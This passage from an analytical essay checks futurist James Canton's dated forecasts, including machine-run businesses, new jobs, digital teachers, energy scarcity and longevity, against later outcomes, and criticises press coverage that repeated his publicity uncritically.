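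Much of the coverage repeated the release almost word for word. Globetrender's *2060 forecast* (2016) left out Hotels.com, so its readers couldn't tell that the predictions came from a company's publicity. The Star's *Sneak a peek at some fantastic hotels of the future* (2017) named the company and told travellers to expect their 2060 hotel to be on Mars. A summary of Forbes' *A World-Renowned Futurist Reveals The Hotel Of The Future* asked what to expect "in the next decade", which brings the date forward by more than 30 years, and repeated the line about three White House administrations. HuffPost came closest to objecting. Its writer was "a little skeptical" because *Back to the Future* had promised hoverboards, but listed the predictions without questioning any of them.

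This was light travel writing, in which reporters aren't expected to investigate claims about things like a robot butler. But such articles later look like independent recognition. Hachette Book Group lists the New York Times among the papers that have run "articles about Dr. Canton", but Feder's report in the Times was about nanotechnology and only cited him.

Editors working on the online encyclopedia entry on Canton had the same difficulty, and in 2018 they added a warning that it relied too heavily on primary sources, meaning material from people or organisations directly involved. A shortened version of the entry has seven references, two of them newspaper stories. These are Carl Nolte's San Francisco Chronicle piece of December 2015, headlined as a preview of the city in ten years, and Drew Gough's article on travel in 2060, which the Globe and Mail ran in the same week as the hotel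 publicity. The other five are a government report and pages from organisations or projects in which Canton took part.

No article about Canton from 2025 or 2026 has turned up. The undated A-Speakers page lists a keynote called "TechnoFutures", also the title of his first book.

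## Dated forecasts compared with what happened

Canton sells his forecasts partly on their accuracy, so it is fair to check them. The Institute for Global Futures (IGF) advertises him as "noted for his accurate forecasts", and Penguin, in its description of *The Extreme Future*, tells readers that the right information about trends makes it "possible to identify probable outcomes". McCormick (2007), in *The Change-Agent CIO*, began an interview with him by asking whether it is possible to know the future and answering that Canton thinks it is.

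To score a forecast, a reader needs a date and a measurable threshold. If there is no date, the forecaster can always reply that the event is still coming, and unless the threshold is measurable, people who agree on the facts can still honestly disagree about whether the event happened. A probability also helps, because if the event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a one-in-ten chance has made a much smaller mistake than one who was sure of it.

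Weather forecasters score probability forecasts with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). If the event doesn't happen, a 10 per cent forecast scores 0.1² = 0.01 and a 100 per cent forecast scores 1, the worst possible result. Canton usually writes "will" and gives no probability. Reading every "will" as 100 per cent would be harsh, since few people mean it so literally. Rougher verdicts suit his forecasts better: right, partly right, wrong, too vague to score, or not yet due. A forecast without a date counts as too vague, even if it describes a specific event.

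### The 2015 press release

The best single list of Canton's dated forecasts is the press release his publisher issued for *Future Smart* through PR Newswire on 28 January 2015. It lists topics he could discuss with journalists and describes the book as the result of "a five-year global forecasting study". A publicist may have shortened his wording.

| Forecast | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The mobile internet transforms business and society, connecting all products, industries, people and markets | 2020 | Partly right |
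| Smart machines design, manage and service 40 per cent of all global businesses, without humans | 2025 | Wrong |
| 70 per cent of the jobs available have not been created yet | 2025 | Wrong |
| Medical advances make it immoral not to use stem cells | 2025 | Too vague to score |
| Engineering to deal with climate change is the largest new entrepreneurial market, worth trillions | 2030 | Not yet due |
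| Digital teachers are in demand over human ones in more than 150 nations | 2030 | Not yet due |
| Regenerative medicine extends the human lifespan to 150 years | No date | Too vague to score |
| Climate change is the next world war and upends nations | No date | Too vague to score |
| An Apple watch sequences DNA to predict illness | No date | Too vague to score |

Canton was right that the mobile internet would transform business and society by 2020, although this was a fairly safe forecast in 2015, when smartphones were already common. He overstated its reach by saying "all", since roughly two in five people worldwide were still not using the internet in 2020 and most products on sale had no connection to it.

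In his forecast about jobs, Canton evidently used "created" to mean new kinds of work, since his examples were nanotechnology, robotics and 3D printing. On that reading he was wrong by a wide margin, because most people with jobs in 2025 still worked in long-established occupations such as teaching, nursing, driving, farming and retail. "Created" could also refer to any new post an employer opens, but nearly every vacancy in 2025 was new in that trivial sense.

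*Human body part designers and guided Space tours?*, a Microsoft article promoting a report on the jobs of 2025, gives a similar number. It credits the US Department of Labor with the claim that around 65 per cent of school pupils will move into careers that don't exist yet. That claim is weaker than Canton's, because pupils have their whole working lives to make the move, while he was describing the entire job market ten years ahead.

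Canton dated his stem-cell forecast but set no threshold for judging it, and he didn't say which treatments or whose morality he meant. Doctors had been treating leukaemia with stem cells from bone marrow for decades, so on a narrow reading the forecast was true before he made it. In late 2023 British and American regulators approved a treatment for sickle-cell disease that edits the patient's own blood stem cells. For most illnesses, though, stem-cell treatments were still experimental in 2025, and it was not immoral for a patient to refuse one.

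The Apple forecast, by contrast, names a specific product but gives no date. Apple had announced its watch four months before the press release. Later models can detect an irregular heartbeat, which fits Canton's broader point about catching problems early, but they don't sequence DNA. As for living to 150, the longest confirmed human life is 122 years.

### Forty per cent of businesses without humans

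The forecast about smart machines is the most precise in the list, and the press release gives the year missing from the publisher's blurb.

Canton used the verbs "design", "manage" and "service". To meet his description, a business would need software or robots to decide what it sells and how it operates, make daily decisions about money, staffing and supplies, and handle customers and repairs. People could still own it and take the profits, but it would not be running without humans if employees did the routine work or a manager had to approve the machines' decisions. A firm with a chatbot on its website would not qualify, nor would an automated warehouse with a human manager.

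No survey counts such businesses, but surveys of AI use give a rough ceiling, because a firm run by smart machines must also use AI. A quarter of US businesses use it, according to the Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Even if every one of those businesses had got rid of all its people, the American share would be only 25 per cent. If the United States had a tenth of the world's businesses, the other nine tenths would then need an average of (40 − 0.1 × 25) ÷ 0.9, or about 42 per cent, to bring the world total up to 40 per cent.

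This argument has a gap, because the Census survey covers only businesses with employees and would miss a firm that had none. About four in five American businesses have no employees, but nearly all of these are self-employed people, such as hairdressers and freelance designers, who do the work themselves.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) provides a second upper limit. In the consulting firm's survey, 37 per cent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit. This is higher than the Census figure, largely because McKinsey's respondents tend to work for bigger companies. The test is also very easy to meet, since a bank that saved a little on customer calls would count. Both surveys are from 2026, which allows Canton's forecast an extra year.

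Canton's forecast that smart machines would run 40 per cent of large companies "without humans" by 2025 was wrong by a long way. He could well have been right if he had written that they would help to run those companies. A company of 50 counts as a user of AI if a few of its staff draft reports with a chatbot, but to do without staff it would have to automate every task, including checking work, handling unusual cases and dealing with angry customers.

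### The forecasts for 2030

In 2015, Canton forecast digital teachers, which he called avatars, that would draw on a vast AI system over the internet, speak more than 100 languages and teach any subject with a master's expertise. Much of this exists already, and Canton deserves credit for what was then a bold forecast. Chatbots can explain most school and university subjects in dozens of languages, in text or aloud. They are less reliable in languages with little written material, and they still make mistakes.

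For the forecast to come true, people in more than 150 nations, over three quarters of the world's countries, would also have to want AI teachers more than human ones. A pupil who asks a chatbot about her homework after a day at school is using both. Schools also look after children while their parents work, and many pupils need an adult in the room to get them to start working. UNESCO has estimated that the world needs 44 million more teachers by 2030, which suggests strong demand for human teachers, although such a large shortage also gives governments a good reason to try software. A fair test in 2030 would be whether more pupils enrol in courses taught by AI than in courses taught by people, and no country appears to be close to that.

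The forecast for climate engineering looks better. The International Energy Agency put the world's investment in clean energy at about $2 trillion in 2024, so the market has probably already reached Canton's "trillions" if solar farms and power grids count. It is less clear that climate engineering will be the *largest* new market for entrepreneurs, since AI is an obvious rival.

### *The Extreme Future* after 20 years

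*The Extreme Future* came out on 21 September 2006, so its 20-year horizon ended in September 2026. A reader, Janhavi Dadhania, transcribed extracts from the book and posted them online, with some errors. In one dated claim from these extracts, Canton wrote that Europe and Japan had invested wisely in nuclear power and in alternatives such as wind, and that by 2020 this mix would prove "strategically smart".

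This forecast was partly right. Renewables overtook fossil fuels in the European Union's electricity supply in 2020. But in Japan, nuclear power fell from more than a quarter of the country's electricity in 2010 to about a twentieth in 2020 because of the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Canton could hardly have foreseen the earthquake and tsunami, but a nuclear accident is a risk for any forecast about nuclear power.

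Canton was also confident about medicine. *The Top 10 Longevity Trends and The Extreme Future*, a post by Ecumen, a provider of services for older people, reproduces a list by Canton from when the book was new. The first item is that within ten years human beings living beyond 100 "will be accepted reality". This forecast is too vague to score, and in one sense it was already true, because the US census had counted about 50,000 people aged 100 or over in 2000.

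In *Life at 140?*, a CNN interview about the book, Canton went further, saying that cancer and diabetes would be "managed diseases in a decade", or by about 2016. Patients had been managing diabetes with insulin since the 1920s, and by 2016 new drugs had turned some cancers into long-term conditions. But cancer still killed about 600,000 Americans that year, so he was partly right at best. He also expected medicine to eliminate 70 or 80 per cent of diseases "very shortly". He gave no date, but 20 years seems a generous reading of that phrase.

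Unlike most of Canton's interviewers, CNN asked two academics for their opinion. Michael Smyer of Boston College called his view "pretty optimistic" and didn't expect such progress within 10 or 15 years. Anne Newman, an epidemiologist at the University of Pittsburgh, said that more people were reaching old age but that the lifespan of the species had not increased. They were right. American life expectancy at birth was 75.2 years for men and 80.4 for women in 2004, according to CNN, and 75.8 and 81.1 in 2023, after a sharp fall and recovery during the pandemic.

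Energy was the first of the book's ten trends. In an interview around the time of a lecture in Singapore in August 2008, Canton told Naguran, in *Dr James Canton on the Future of Energy*, that energy would start to slow growth by 2015 and that by 2020 there would be barely enough fuel of any kind for the global economy. Both forecasts were wrong. The price of oil had reached a record in July 2008, but by January 2015 it was below $50 a barrel, about a third of that record, and in 2019, before the pandemic cut demand, the world had plenty of fuel.

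Canton qualified this forecast with "unless you have a new innovation on energy". The new drilling methods for American shale oil and gas fit that description, as does the collapse in the price of solar panels. But innovation is his main subject, and these were two of the most important innovations of the period.

In the same interview he forecast that the economies of up to a third of the OPEC countries, the main oil exporters, would shrink over the next decade and a half, and that some would "crash". This was partly right. Several of them shrank after the oil price fell in 2014, and Venezuela's economy lost about three quarters of its output, though misgovernment and American sanctions contributed heavily to that loss. However, he expected them to suffer because customers would buy less of their oil. That is hard to reconcile with a world that has barely enough fuel, because a real shortage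 would have made the countries with oil richer.

Reviewers attributed more startling claims to the book. According to the World Future Society's review, which IGF reprints on its page for the book, Canton expected more than a billion millionaires by 2025. The bank UBS counted about 60 million in 2024. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that his list of top jobs for 2015 included "organ cloners". Both forecasts would be wrong as reported, but a reviewer can easily misstate a number or miss a qualification, so neither should count against him unless the book's own wording confirms it.

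### Forecasts for one year and for five

Canton did better when forecasting only a year ahead. *The Global Futures Forecast* (Canton, 2011) listed 20 trends for the coming year, a few with numbers. He expected Facebook to have between 800 million and one billion members in 2011. Facebook began the year with about 600 million and ended it with 845 million monthly users, so he was right, and the forecast was not an easy one. He also predicted that Apple would pay more than $1 billion to people producing material for the iPhone and iPad, which was right if app developers count. Apple's cumulative payments to developers rose from $2.5 billion in June 2011 to $4 billion the following January.

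Canton expected that in 2011 there would be more than five billion "ClickStreamers", his name for consumers who live on the mobile web. He was wrong, as only about 2.3 billion people used the internet at all that year. There were nearly six billion mobile phone subscriptions, so he may have assumed that everyone with a phone was online. Most of the other trends have no number to check. For example, he said only that robots smarter than humans "are coming soon".

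His five-year forecasts in Business Insider's *A futurist reveals the biggest ways tech will transform our lives* appear to date from 2019. The copy on the Indian site is undated, but it uses Facebook's old company name, which was dropped in October 2021, so the five years are over even if the 2019 date is wrong.

The best of these forecasts concerned AI. Business Insider reported Canton's view that smartphones would have access to "vastly intelligent" systems able to do far more than Alexa or Siri, which mostly gave weather reports and looked up answers. He was right, as ChatGPT reached phones in 2023. He also thought a virtual doctor could conduct people's next checkup. Many people now ask chatbots about their symptoms, but the words "could" and "not too distant future" make this forecast too vague to score.

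Canton expected hundreds of companies to compete "for everything from lunar landers to terraforming Mars", which means making the planet habitable. He was partly right. There are hundreds of space start-ups, and a private company, Intuitive Machines, landed a spacecraft on the Moon in February 2024, but nobody is terraforming Mars. He was also partly right that newcomers would challenge the technology giants. He expected them to be firms that understood virtual reality and telepresence, but they were OpenAI and Anthropic, which make AI models. His only forecast about quantum computing was that it would let people "encrypt smarter", which is too vague to judge. So far, quantum computing has mainly affected encryption by threatening it. In 2024 the US government published new encryption standards for ordinary computers to protect data from future quantum machines.

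### How much the misses matter

These verdicts don't give a reliable success rate for Canton's forecasts. Publicists pick the boldest claims for press releases, and bold claims are the most likely to fail. The forecasts here that didn't come from a press release are the ones that survive online with a date and enough of Canton's own wording to judge. The Institute for Global Futures says it has produced its yearly forecast since 1990, and its press list includes dozens of interviews on subjects from mortgages to fitness. The predictions in those yearly forecasts and interviews could be more or less accurate than the ones judged here.

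A proper test would also compare Canton's forecasts with others made at the same time on the same questions. Many experts of his generation were just as hopeful. Elon University, in North Carolina, keeps a list of developments that experts in the early 2000s thought highly likely. For 2016 to 2025, it includes ubiquitous robots, holographic television and devices to control people's emotions.

Canton's defenders can argue that futurists study trend lines rather than exact dates. Blanchard made this argument in IndustryWeek, though he conceded that futurists sometimes get things "outrageously wrong." He wrote that a futurist couldn't say when the Chicago Cubs, a famously unsuccessful baseball team, would next win the World Series, but could say that a win was possible. The Cubs won in 2016, but the futurist would have been equally right if they had kept losing.

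getAbstract's review of *Future Smart* offers a better argument. It called the book's pictures of 2025 "speculations" and noted Canton's aim to "disrupt your thinking", which even a wrong forecast can do. A manager who read in 2015 that machines would soon run 40 per cent of businesses might have asked which jobs in her own company a machine could do, and would have been better prepared for 2023 than one who had never considered it. But if she had believed the number and stopped hiring, she would have harmed her company.

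Planners who use scenarios usually guard against this by writing several contradictory ones and testing their plans against each. Canton gave journalists one future, with dates and percentages, and his firm advertises its accuracy, so readers had reason to take his forecasts literally.
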